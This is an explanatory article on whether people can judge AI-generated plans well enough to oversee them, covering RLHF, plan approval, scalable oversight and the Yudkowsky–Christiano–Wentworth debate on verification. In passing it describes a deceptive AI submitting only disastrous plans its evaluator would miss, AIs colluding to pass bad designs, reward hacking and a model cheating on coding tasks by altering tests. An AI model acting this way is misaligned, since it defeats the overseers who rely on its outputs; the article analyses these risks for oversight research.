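# Can humans judge AI-generated plans well enough to oversee them?

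## How judging outputs is used to oversee AI

People supervise most AI systems by judging their outputs, such as answers, computer programs or proposed plans, rather than how the systems work inside. This is called output evaluation. The evaluator is the person who scores, approves or rejects an output, with or without help from another AI, and their verdict affects what happens next.

A plan is a proposed course of action, such as a research proposal or a set of changes to a company's software. Plans are hard to judge because their value depends on events that have not happened when the evaluator reads them.

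People judge AI outputs at three points. Developers train models on human judgments, users approve plans before an AI system carries them out, and someone decides whether to accept the finished work.

### Judgment as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the points on the screen. Nobody knows how to write down a scoring rule for a tactful reply or a good summary, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to produce outputs that people rate highly.

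In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the modern form of the method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

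Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and their procedure became the standard one. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The team then generated four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. Each ranking gave between six pairwise comparisons (for four outputs) and 36 (for nine).

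Asking a person to score every output during training would cost far too much, so a second network learns to predict the raters' choices. This reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, *r*. The method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B depends only on the gap between their two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two outputs have equal scores, the reward model assigns each an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices.

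In the last step, the language model answers another set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier, imitation-trained model, to keep the language model from exploiting the reward model's errors.

In that last step, the language model trains on a prediction of human approval, and no person looks at its outputs. Human approval is itself noisy. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group about 70% of the time. Some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, since two careful readers can prefer different stories. The method still worked well for its purpose, and the contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained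 this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with a revision dated November 2026, describes two large additions. When a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics problems and much code, developers train the model on the result. For other tasks, AI judges do much of the rating, sometimes using a rubric (a list of criteria for one prompt). Much of the reason is price. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, and an AI rating less than a cent. He does not expect human data to disappear. As a rule of thumb, he treats human ratings as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI ratings as consistent but biased in ways that can carry over into the trained model.

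### Approval before action, acceptance after it

Once a system is in use, people judge its outputs one at a time. The most familiar case is coding agents, AI systems that read and change software largely on their own. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an optional plan mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the agent studies the code and drafts a plan, and the program blocks edits until the user approves it. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes the same arrangement in a rival product and recommends it for ambiguous or high-impact work, but not for obvious bug fixes. Claude Code also has a manual mode, which requires the user's permission for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

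Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). One reason may be that a plan arrives once and states a purpose, whereas permission prompts can interrupt a user dozens of times in an afternoon. Most single commands are also harmless, which must account for part of the gap. Neither percentage measures how often users were right. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default on most of its subscription plans.

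*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an early research agenda for the field, points out that an agent may need to take too many risky actions, or take them too fast, for a person to check them.

Acceptance comes at the end, when the evaluator decides whether to merge the code or publish the paper. Anthropic says its customers' engineering work is moving from watching an agent make each edit towards reviewing what it has built after a long unattended session. A reviewer can run a finished program, which gives far better evidence than a description of what it will do. But a review at this stage is too late to prevent any damage the agent did while working.

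### Would it work, is it safe, is it what was wanted?

A single verdict on a plan combines answers to several questions. For the fictional office-cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues use as their running example, the questions are whether the plan will get the office clean, whether it is safe (putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet is not), and whether it is what the owner wanted. The owner would want the robot to throw out a stray sweet wrapper but not a stray phone, although throwing out either leaves the office equally clean.

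An evaluator can be good at answering one of these questions but not another. The owner knows best which objects matter to her but may know nothing about wiring, while an electrician understands the wiring but doesn't know which objects she cares about.

Ouyang and colleagues had trouble getting contractors to judge whether outputs were safe and whether they matched what users wanted. The contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each user meant, and the team acknowledged that they could guess wrong. The team at first asked contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. It asked instead about narrower criteria, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Contractors could judge these from the text alone, but the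 harm the team cared about would happen later, when people used the text.

The team also changed how it weighted the questions. It put helpfulness to the user first during training, then asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Because a reward model returns one number, somebody has to decide how much each question counts towards it.

### Outputs, outcomes and processes

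Besides reading a plan, people can assess it by carrying it out and observing the outcome. In the recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher and one of the leaders of OpenAI's work on RLHF in 2022, gives chess as an easy case because one can see who won without understanding the strategy. His hard case is economic policy, where he doubts that anyone has a good system for telling which policies are good. Governments do carry out policies, but the outcomes arrive slowly and are mixed up with everything else that happened in the economy. Waiting for the outcome is also no safeguard if a plan could fail irreversibly.

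A third way is to examine the process that led to the output. For example, someone reviewing an agent's code can read the log of commands and tests it ran. Lambert describes a similar choice in training, where some reward models learn only from whether the final answer is correct and others score each step. The first kind counts a lucky answer reached by bad reasoning as a success. The boundary between process and output is blurry for language models, because the steps a model writes down are also output. Inspecting the network's internal computation examines the process more directly, but it is a different kind of work from reading text.

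### Cannot judge, or too costly to judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable as AI systems improve. The term has had two meanings. Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of training a system when thorough evaluation takes too much time. Ideally, an office-cleaning robot would be trained on how happy the owner would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so training relies on quicker checks, such as looking for visible dirt, which a robot can pass by hiding the mess under the rug.

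Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists two difficulties, the expense of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what humans must evaluate. Leike presents the second as a graph. As AI progresses, systems can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise. He expects RLHF to start failing once systems do tasks too hard for people to reliably evaluate.

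To study the ability problem, researchers need to know when the evaluators are wrong. Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, in which they choose a task that the AI does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the AI without expert help, and experts then grade the result. The grades let researchers find mistakes without waiting for their consequences. The design works only while some experts are better than the AI at the task.

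The forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people think too much about AI outputs that no human could ever understand. It considers a different case more central, in which a person could understand any one of an AI's actions with enough time, but there are too many actions to give each one that much time. One commenter gives the example of an agent that submits a change to a code base. A reviewer has to rate how good the change is and decide whether it does active harm, for instance by opening a security hole. A team could spend a month reviewing one change, but not a month on each of thousands.

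The time reviewers can spend on each action then matters. If ranking the outputs for each of Ouyang and colleagues' 33,000 prompts took one minute, the whole job would take 550 hours. If each prompt needed an eight-hour day of study, the job would take one person more than 130 years of full-time work, even though that person could manage any single ranking. Delay is a separate constraint, since an agent may sit idle while it waits for a reviewer, and some kinds of training work worse when the ratings arrive late.

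When outputs are expensive to judge, more money and better tools help. Training on far fewer labels, each made with far more care, might also help, and the post suggests this could be the best approach for very capable models. None of these remedies helps an evaluator who could not judge the output even with unlimited time. The post concedes that this distinction disappears for sufficiently subtle actions, because checking just one would take more than the whole project's budget. It says such actions will probably be rare at first, assuming that the first AI systems able to transform society will not be much smarter than people. The distinction is less reassuring to anyone who rejects that assumption.

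### What selection does to an evaluator's errors

Errors that hardly matter when an evaluator judges one plan can matter a great deal when the evaluator picks the highest-scoring of many. For example, suppose the evaluator sees only a plan's score, which is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because value and error vary equally, on average half of any score is true value and half is error.

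If someone draws 10 plans and picks the one with the highest score, that plan has, on average, a score of about 2.2 and a true value of about 1.1. With 1,000 plans, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. The larger search picks a better plan on average, even though the score exceeds the plan's true value by more.

Now suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is a disaster that scores 6. A search of 10 plans has about a 1% chance of including at least one disaster, and a search of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. Ordinary plans almost never score 6, so a search that includes a disaster nearly always picks it. Even if the disaster were merely worthless, with a true value of 0, the plans picked by the 1,000-plan search would have an average true value of about 0.9, compared with about 1.1 for the 10-plan search. If the disaster's true value were minus 10, the average would be about minus 5.4 for the larger search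 and 1.0 for the smaller one. The evaluator is equally good in both searches. They differ only in optimization pressure, which is how hard a search pushes towards whatever scores highest.

RLHF applies this kind of pressure because training moves a model towards whatever the reward model scores well. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar case with three possible outputs, in which the worst output has a superficial feature that earns it the highest reward. That output appears only 2% of the time before training, so the reward looks informative at first, but training makes the output more common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation of the general mechanism, in which strong optimization moves a model towards kinds of output that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends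 mostly on surface signs of quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimized against an imperfect reward model and found that quality, as judged by a stronger reward model, could eventually fall. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they simply picked the highest-scoring of many samples.

Real errors may not be normally distributed, and the effect of harder selection depends heavily on their distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on what happens as the error's tail grows heavier, meaning that extreme errors become more common relative to extreme true values. Harder selection first helps less, then becomes useless, and eventually does harm. Testing the evaluator on a modest sample will often miss the problem, because a disaster that occurs in one of every 1,000 plans would appear in a trial of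 100 less than 10% of the time.

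## The argument that no powerful plan can be checked by humans

In the examples so far, an evaluator's score gave at least some information about a plan's quality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people cannot count on this for the plans that matter most. His best-known statement of this argument is MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a list of 43 points about why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking, is likely to kill everyone. Points 28, 29, 30 and 36 concern whether people can check what such a system proposes.

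Yudkowsky thinks safe AGI is possible in principle. He says people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. But he worries that the builders of a dangerous enough system will get no second attempt. Engineers normally find out that a plan is bad by trying it, and then fix what went wrong. If failure would kill everyone, they have to recognize a bad plan before they try it.

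### The argument, step by step

The argument relies on what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, an action that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He thinks somebody has to perform one because chips and knowledge spread. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer being able to. A careful developer who builds only a weak, harmless system doesn't stop the others.

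His usual example of a pivotal act is sending out microscopic machines to find and burn all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He offers this as a slight overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take, not as a recommendation.

Set out as numbered steps, the argument is:

1. A powerful AI searches options that people never consider, so they cannot foresee everything it might propose.
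2. Its proposals take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand.
3. If people cannot already perform a pivotal act, an AI's plan for one will rely on facts they do not know.
4. Without those facts, people cannot work out all the plan's results.
5. So no output is both powerful enough to end the danger and checkable by people before they use it.

Yudkowsky illustrates the missing facts with an air conditioner. Suppose someone shows a correct design for one to people in the thirteenth century. In the design, a liquid evaporates at low pressure indoors and takes heat from the room. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hot enough to give up that heat outside. A smith could follow the drawings of the pipes and the pump and still have no idea why the air would come out cold, because nobody knew the physics. Yudkowsky applies the example to human minds. People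 understand their own brains poorly, so he expects that a superintelligence could manipulate its operators by methods they would not understand even if they saw them.

The smith could, however, switch on a working machine and feel the cold air. People can often find out whether something works without understanding why. But a trial reveals only the effects that someone thinks to measure. For decades, manufacturers filled refrigerators and air conditioners with chlorofluorocarbons. Their engineers understood the machines thoroughly, but chemists did not warn until 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. That damage was slow enough for governments to phase the gases out, whereas Yudkowsky is concerned with plans that would leave no time for correction.

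### How much an evaluator has to know

The first two steps have wide support, even among researchers who reject the conclusion. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records how far eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, agreed with each point on Yudkowsky's list. The claim that a powerful AI searches options people don't was among those they agreed with most. One respondent strongly agreed that people cannot judge consequences by inspecting outputs, and thought this especially important where consequences are hard to observe or to trace to a cause, which the respondent considered the norm in many important fields.

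Still, an evaluator judging one plan does not need to have thought of all the alternatives. The size of the search matters mainly because a larger search is more likely to include a disastrous plan that scores well, as in the earlier example of 1,000 plans.

The third step, that the plan must rely on unknown facts, needs more support than Yudkowsky gives it. He argues that the AI must know at least one thing people did not, namely that a certain sequence of actions leads to the world they want. But a plan can be new to people in this way and still be easy to follow. The smith does not know the relevant law of nature, but often people fail to think of a plan only because they lack time. An AI that reads a company's entire code base overnight might find a security hole that the programmers would never have found, then explain it to them in ten minutes using only what they already knew. Paul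 Christiano, the alignment researcher who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 that checking work is usually easier than producing it.

A plan for a pivotal act might or might not depend on new science. Building microscopic machines that hunt down chips almost certainly would, but a workable scheme for inspecting data centres under a treaty would mostly involve law and engineering that existing experts could understand.

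The argument also sets a very high standard for checking, since nobody can work out *all* the results of a plan, even one made by another person. A building inspector doesn't know how tenants will use a block of flats, but she approves it because she can rule out collapse and blocked fire exits. An evaluator of AI plans could likewise approve only plans whose worst effects she can rule out, and reject all others, including good plans she doesn't understand.

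This is much easier than predicting everything, but the inspector knows what to look for because buildings have been failing for thousands of years. An unfamiliar technology may cause harm in a way that nobody thought to rule out, as CFCs did when they damaged the ozone layer. Reviewers could avoid this by rejecting anything unfamiliar, but they would then reject most plans that go beyond what people already know how to do.

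Another DeepMind respondent mostly agreed that people cannot evaluate consequences directly, but suggested that they might do so indirectly by evaluating the AI's reasoning. In the air conditioner's case, the designer would explain that evaporating liquids absorb heat, and the smith could test this by wetting his arm and standing in a breeze. He could check several links in the explanation this way before anyone built the machine. But the AI's explanation may not be its real reason for proposing the plan. It may also be true but incomplete, since even a perfect account of why the air comes out cold would not mention the ozone layer.

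### Honest mistakes and deception

Yudkowsky defends the high standard by comparing the AI to a human opponent. He writes that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that domain. Nobody could be that sure, he adds, even about an equally intelligent person who did not share their goals and was "trying to fool" them. An intent to deceive greatly changes the odds that people can check a plan, but the five steps do not mention it.

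Suppose an evaluator catches 99% of disastrous plans. If the AI merely makes mistakes, and 1 in 1,000 of its plans would be disastrous, the chance that a given plan is disastrous and she accepts it is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the AI is trying to get a disastrous plan accepted and can predict which ones she will miss. If it privately drafts 500 disastrous plans, and she would miss each one independently with a probability of 1%, there is a 99.3% chance that she would miss at least one. The AI submits only a plan she would miss, so she offers almost no protection even though her ability to spot disastrous plans hasn't changed.

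The calculation assumes that the AI can predict her mistakes, and point 20 of MIRI's list gives a reason to think it could. Human raters make systematic errors, which a model can learn. Training can exploit these errors even when no AI intends to deceive anyone. But people can at least ask an honest AI where its plan might go wrong, and its answer will help. A deceptive AI's answer is just another output that the evaluator has to judge.

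The case against human checking is far stronger if the AI is already an adversary. For the DeepMind team, one of the main open questions behind the disagreements was whether AI systems would become useful for alignment research or cooperation before they became capable of advanced deception. About a year later, the researcher who ran the survey thought that deception was lagging a bit behind usefulness so far, but that this could change.

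### One decisive act or many smaller ones

Point 30, which contains the conclusion that no pivotal output is checkable, was among the most controversial in the DeepMind survey. Both recorded comments on it disagree. One gives Christiano's reason, that verification is easier than generation, and the other objects to the idea of a pivotal act.

That second objection came up repeatedly. The need for a pivotal act was among the claims the team disagreed with most. Its members accepted that the world must get through the period in which a developer could build a catastrophic AI, but not that a few people would have to end that period with a single dramatic action. One respondent suggested better uses for an AGI, such as explaining the risks of misalignment, improving regulation or helping alignment research advance faster than other AI research. Another thought that an understandable strategy,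 carried out at a human pace, would probably be enough.

If they are right, the conclusion is much weaker. Legislators can read a proposed regulation, argue about it, try it and amend it. Yudkowsky answers that measures like these are too weak. Having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be "cool", he writes, but it wouldn't prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Here the two sides disagree more about politics and the AI industry than about people's ability to read plans. The first two questions on the team's list of cruxes were how powerful a plan needs to be to save the world, and whether global cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work.

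Eight people from one laboratory are a small sample, and some of them rated a one-sentence summary of each point instead of the original. The raters also tended to agree with a statement while doubting that it made disaster much more likely, but a single rating could not record both opinions. The written comments are therefore more informative than the scores.

By March 2023, the team was describing its position on point 30 as a trade-off. It expected more powerful systems to be somewhat harder to understand, but saw no fundamental obstacle. In its view, developers can make a system's plans easier to check by giving up some of its power. Yudkowsky claims that a system weak enough for humans to check its plans would be too weak to produce one that could save anyone.

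Splitting a large plan into modest steps is one way to make that trade. People can look at the result of each step before they approve the next, so they make a series of short predictions instead of one long one. This helps most when they can undo a bad step. It helps less when two steps that look harmless separately do damage together, or when nobody recognises an irreversible step in time.

### The argument restated in 2025

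Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, brought the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One proposal they reject is to have AI work out how to align a superintelligence. In a passage quoted in the forum post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, they argue that a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem. "You'd need an AI smart enough to exceed humanity's geniuses," they write, and nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment. As in the 2022 version, where the task was burning GPUs rather than solving alignment, any AI able to produce the answer is too capable for people to trust that answer.

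MIRI has also called for a moratorium on building AI that would last decades. This is compatible with point 30, which covers only acts that people cannot carry out themselves. A treaty to stop building AI does not need a superhuman planner, and diplomats can check its terms.

The post, a critique of the book, disputes the need for an AI beyond human genius. It proposes starting with AI agents that can do machine-learning research projects that would take a human expert 12 months, and assumes that developers can still reliably check work of that size. The developers would ask these agents to build a successor that the developers could trust with 24-month projects, that successor would build another, and so on. For the scheme to work, building a trustworthy 24-month agent must itself take a human expert no more than 12 months.

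The weaker agents also have to be able to judge the stronger one, and the post suggests two ways they could do this. Many 12-month agents could work together to score a single 24-month agent. Or they could collect hard forecasting questions from historical data and withhold the answers from the agent in training, so that they can grade predictions they could not have made themselves. As the work gets harder to evaluate, more AI labour goes into evaluating it. People check only the first agents and each generation then checks the next, so no person has to check a plan from a superintelligence.

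Commenters doubted that anyone could check the work of even the first AI in the chain. One noted that Anthropic's model Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour. A program can at least detect some kinds of cheating on code, such as altering the tests. It is much harder to tell whether a proposed change to an AI will make it more likely to follow instructions or help it escape oversight. The post's author replied that the first AI needn't be much smarter than people or do much more work than they can evaluate.

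That reply makes the problem more manageable than judging a superintelligence, but it depends heavily on the first few checks. If each generation has a 99% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, and one failure spoils everything after it, a chain of 20 handovers succeeds about 82% of the time. At 90%, it succeeds about 12% of the time. The chances could improve if later agents are better at alignment research, but they could also get worse. MIRI warns in point 35 of its list that sufficiently intelligent AIs could make deals with each other, so that an AI employed to check another's design lets a bad one through in return for a share of the gains. The DeepMind team was divided on that point too.

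Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is between the two camps. In an interview recorded on 4 December 2025 with Rob Wiblin of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said catastrophic misalignment was plausible but not the likely outcome. He declined to argue against Yudkowsky's views in detail because, he said, whenever he disputes one part, another part seems to give it a different meaning. He thinks the arguments show that misaligned goals are plausible, but doesn't see how Yudkowsky concludes that they are extremely likely.

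Shah nevertheless shares the worry about oversight. He first became concerned about misalignment because superhuman models might make arguments that people struggle to follow. The models of late 2025 were mostly not like that, so he did not regard their good behaviour as much evidence about later ones. He is hopeful because he expects AI to improve fairly smoothly relative to the computing power and labour put into it, which would let researchers see many problems coming. His team plans between three months and five years ahead, and he considers it "sheer hubris" to claim to have identified every problem that superintelligence will bring. He said that if the team is unprepared for the next stage, the options include slowing down or pausing.

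He also described a training method that illustrates the trade-off between power and understandability. Suppose an AI has to write software and the tests for it. It could first write tests that are too easy, then write faulty code that passes them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also reinforces the earlier decision to write easy tests. Shah's team trained models on each step separately. An overseer, either a person or another AI, estimates how useful a step will be for what comes later, and the final result never affects the reward for earlier steps. The AI then has no incentive to write easy tests unless the overseer thinks they are a good idea. This works even if the overseer could not have spotted the trick.

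The method also discourages good ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. Wiblin pointed out that people grading AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, would have marked down its unexpectedly brilliant moves. Shah agreed that this can't be fully avoided, because brilliant insights and tricks "look basically the same" to an observer. The AI can get some of these ideas approved by explaining why its plan will work, so that the overseer "just has to verify it". With a sufficiently capable overseer it could get all of them approved, though Shah doubts that anyone will achieve this in practice. A plan that works for reasons no overseer can follow would earn no reward, and Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act requires that kind of plan.

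No one knows how much the method would reduce performance on ordinary work. Shah guessed that it might even improve the performance of 2025 models, because feedback on each step identifies which of a model's many actions were good. The method would also require much more human input, and his team's experiments did not test his guess.

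## The dispute over whether checking is easier than producing

If judging work takes much less skill than doing it, people could give research to an AI that is better at it than they are and still reject the bad results. Paul Christiano thinks this is roughly the situation. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he called Yudkowsky's claim that people could not check an AI's most important plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that the claim fits badly with experience of research and development, where checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has since argued against him, and in 2024 traced most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this one point.

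### Christiano's examples

When a reader asked for five or ten examples from different fields, Christiano replied that it is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to confirm that software is good than to write it. He said physicists can confirm that general relativity explains known phenomena far more easily than they could have invented the theory, and that testing a new graphics chip or quantum computer is much easier than building one. He also cited philosophy, futurism and ideas for aligning AI, but conceded that the evidence there is less objective.

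He attached conditions to several of these examples. A machine-learning paper rarely contains enough data to judge it, so the checker needs the code or an independent replication. Someone checking software needs to use the program, hear a clear explanation of what the programmer did and why, and have good tests. For chips, he called the claim "completely clear" if the checker can run experiments on the finished product.

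Christiano's claim that checking is easier than producing is well supported when people can try the product out. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of Instagram, which took a team of engineers years to code, though anyone can quickly see whether the site is working. A plan that nobody can safely try is more like a chip that exists only as a drawing. Christiano thinks checking the drawing is almost certainly easier than producing it too, but says he has less first-hand experience with such cases.

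In theoretical computer science, his best-known field, he says even a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea. But recognising that a result matters is different from checking its proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow admits in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, one of the most celebrated results in his field. He writes that you sometimes have to trust the authors and the other people who you hope have read the paper. AI may make this kind of trust more common. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, needed another AI's help to read an AI's proof of a conjecture she had worked on for years.

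### Problems that are easy to check by definition

Many people who find Christiano's claim obvious are thinking of a question in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly.

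For example, suppose the task is to find numbers in the list 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2 that add up to 9. Each number is either in or out, so there are 2⁶ = 64 subsets to try. But if someone suggests 4 and 5, one addition confirms the answer. With 60 numbers there are more than a billion billion subsets, and a computer trying a billion every second would need about 36 years to get through them all. Checking a proposed answer would still take fewer than 60 additions. There are cleverer methods than trying every subset, but nobody knows one that is fast for every list.

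If P equalled NP, a fast method would exist for this problem and for every other problem in NP. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Fortnow agrees, but he wrote in December 2026 that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity).

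Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objects that this comparison assumes what it is supposed to show. A problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check. Even if P and NP differ, that shows only that some of these problems are hard to solve, not that research papers or company strategies are easy to check.

One commenter defended a more careful version of the claim, that for any fixed yes-or-no question, checking can't be harder than producing, because a checker can always ignore the evidence and solve the problem from scratch. That is correct, but it helps little when a human evaluates an AI that is better at the task, because she can't solve the problem from scratch.

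The theory also describes how effort grows as inputs get longer, which can be a poor guide to the effort needed in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that every method for solving one standard problem in NP requires exponentially growing work. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method still searches exhaustively on every input that would fit in any computer's memory. Proving whether P equals NP could likewise leave a reviewer's work unchanged.

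### "Some solution exists" and "nothing ever goes wrong"

Now suppose someone claims that no subset of the same six numbers adds up to 13. The claim is true, but no single subset can prove it. One can try all 64 subsets or look for an argument, and in this case a short argument is enough. The 34 is too big. If the 12 were used, the rest would have to add up to 1, but every number on the list is larger than 1. The other four numbers add up to 14, so getting 13 from them would mean leaving out a 1, and there is no 1 to leave out. For long lists, nobody knows a way of always finding an argument short enough to check quickly.

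It is also easier to show that a program sometimes fails than that it never does. A tester needs only one input that makes the program crash to show that it can fail, but she has to cover every input to show that it can't. A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing a billion of them every second would take 585 years. A mathematical argument can sometimes cover all the inputs at once, but someone has to find that argument first.

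The claim that a plan does no serious harm resembles the claim that a program never fails, because it covers every way events could unfold, including ways nobody has thought of. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of a plan that might hide a dangerous message. Even if there is no such message, that is hard to confirm by reading the plan. The commenter suspected that it would be harder still to decide whether some actions are the first half of a takeover. That is more like deciding who will win a game, which requires considering each possible reply to each move, and then the replies to those.

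Showing that a plan *would* do serious harm takes only one convincing route to disaster. Christiano relies on this. He conceded to Wentworth that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But when someone correctly points out a security hole in a program, it is usually quite easy to confirm. He expects people to use AI systems as critics in this way, and Leike makes the same argument about AI systems that point out possible bugs.

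Another commenter asked how this process would end. An AI names a problem, people fix it, and the AI names another, but no one ever learns that the plan has no more problems. If the AI stops naming problems, there may be none left, or it may have missed some or withheld them on purpose. An AI critic makes bad plans easier to reject, but it doesn't by itself give anyone a good reason to accept a plan.

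Engineers often deal with this by changing what they have to check. Most websites don't let users post raw HTML, the code web pages are written in, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. Instead, they offer a few formatting options that are safe by design. An evaluator of plans can do the same by accepting only plans whose worst effects she can rule out, as the building inspector does.

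### Programs that halt and tall piles of sand

Wentworth's own counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is easy, since it can just print "hello" and finish. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. Producing something with a desired property can therefore be easy even when checking for that property is, in general, impossible.

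Christiano replied that the example compares an easy case of producing with the hardest cases of checking. He gave the simpler example of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a pile twelve inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but he can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, if he asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the rules of arithmetic, he can say "try again".

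The reply works best when the checker can also demand an explanation. One commenter gave the example of numbers that are the product of two primes. It is easy to multiply 89 by 97 and get 8,633, but a checker who sees only 8,633 has to find the factors. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, finding them is so hard that widely used encryption relies on the difficulty. If the producer has to hand over the factors too, the checker only has to confirm that they are prime and multiply them. Several commenters thought Wentworth's halting example left out this kind of supporting evidence that a checker could demand.

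Rejecting whatever is unclear means losing some good plans, and it protects the evaluator only when she notices that a plan is unclear. If a plan seems clear but contains something she has overlooked, she will approve it, and asking for clearer plans may not help.

### Knowing what to look for

Wentworth's most practical objection is that in many fields, most of the difficulty lies in working out which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, which takes expertise. He cites the saying that only a hacker can tell who the good hackers are. A commenter replied that an outsider can at least see whether a particular hack works. Wentworth answered that a good programmer also cares whether other people can understand the code and change it later, which an outsider wouldn't think to ask about.

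In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) extends this to almost everything in his house. He expects that if he researched a random object in depth, he would usually find flaws he would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. For example, his desk and screen may hold his neck at a bad angle for hours, but he feels sore later and has to think about it to work out why.

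He and Christiano had earlier argued at length about single-hose portable air conditioners. These machines blow some of the room's air outside, so warm air leaks in to replace it. A buyer who stands in front of one feels cold air and may never think about the leak. Christiano's best examples are convincing because people can try out the product, but trying it out doesn't reveal a fault that the buyer isn't looking for.

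A person may also be unable to state what she wants. Wentworth says he couldn't define which refrigerator is best by his own long-term values. Even a mathematical proof that one model is best wouldn't help him, because he couldn't tell whether it made the right assumptions about those values. Programmers have a similar difficulty with formal proof checking, where a computer confirms that code meets a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. Wentworth says writing the specification is often at least as much work as writing the code.

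Sometimes even the outcome doesn't show whether someone's work was good. In another of his examples, a hundred people each build one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. If the product fails, the man who built one small connector still doesn't know whether he did his job properly, because finding the faulty part would be a large project of its own.

These cases have little to do with P and NP. As one commenter pointed out, choosing a refrigerator isn't a hard computation that a faster machine could finish, because nobody has written down what the computation would be.

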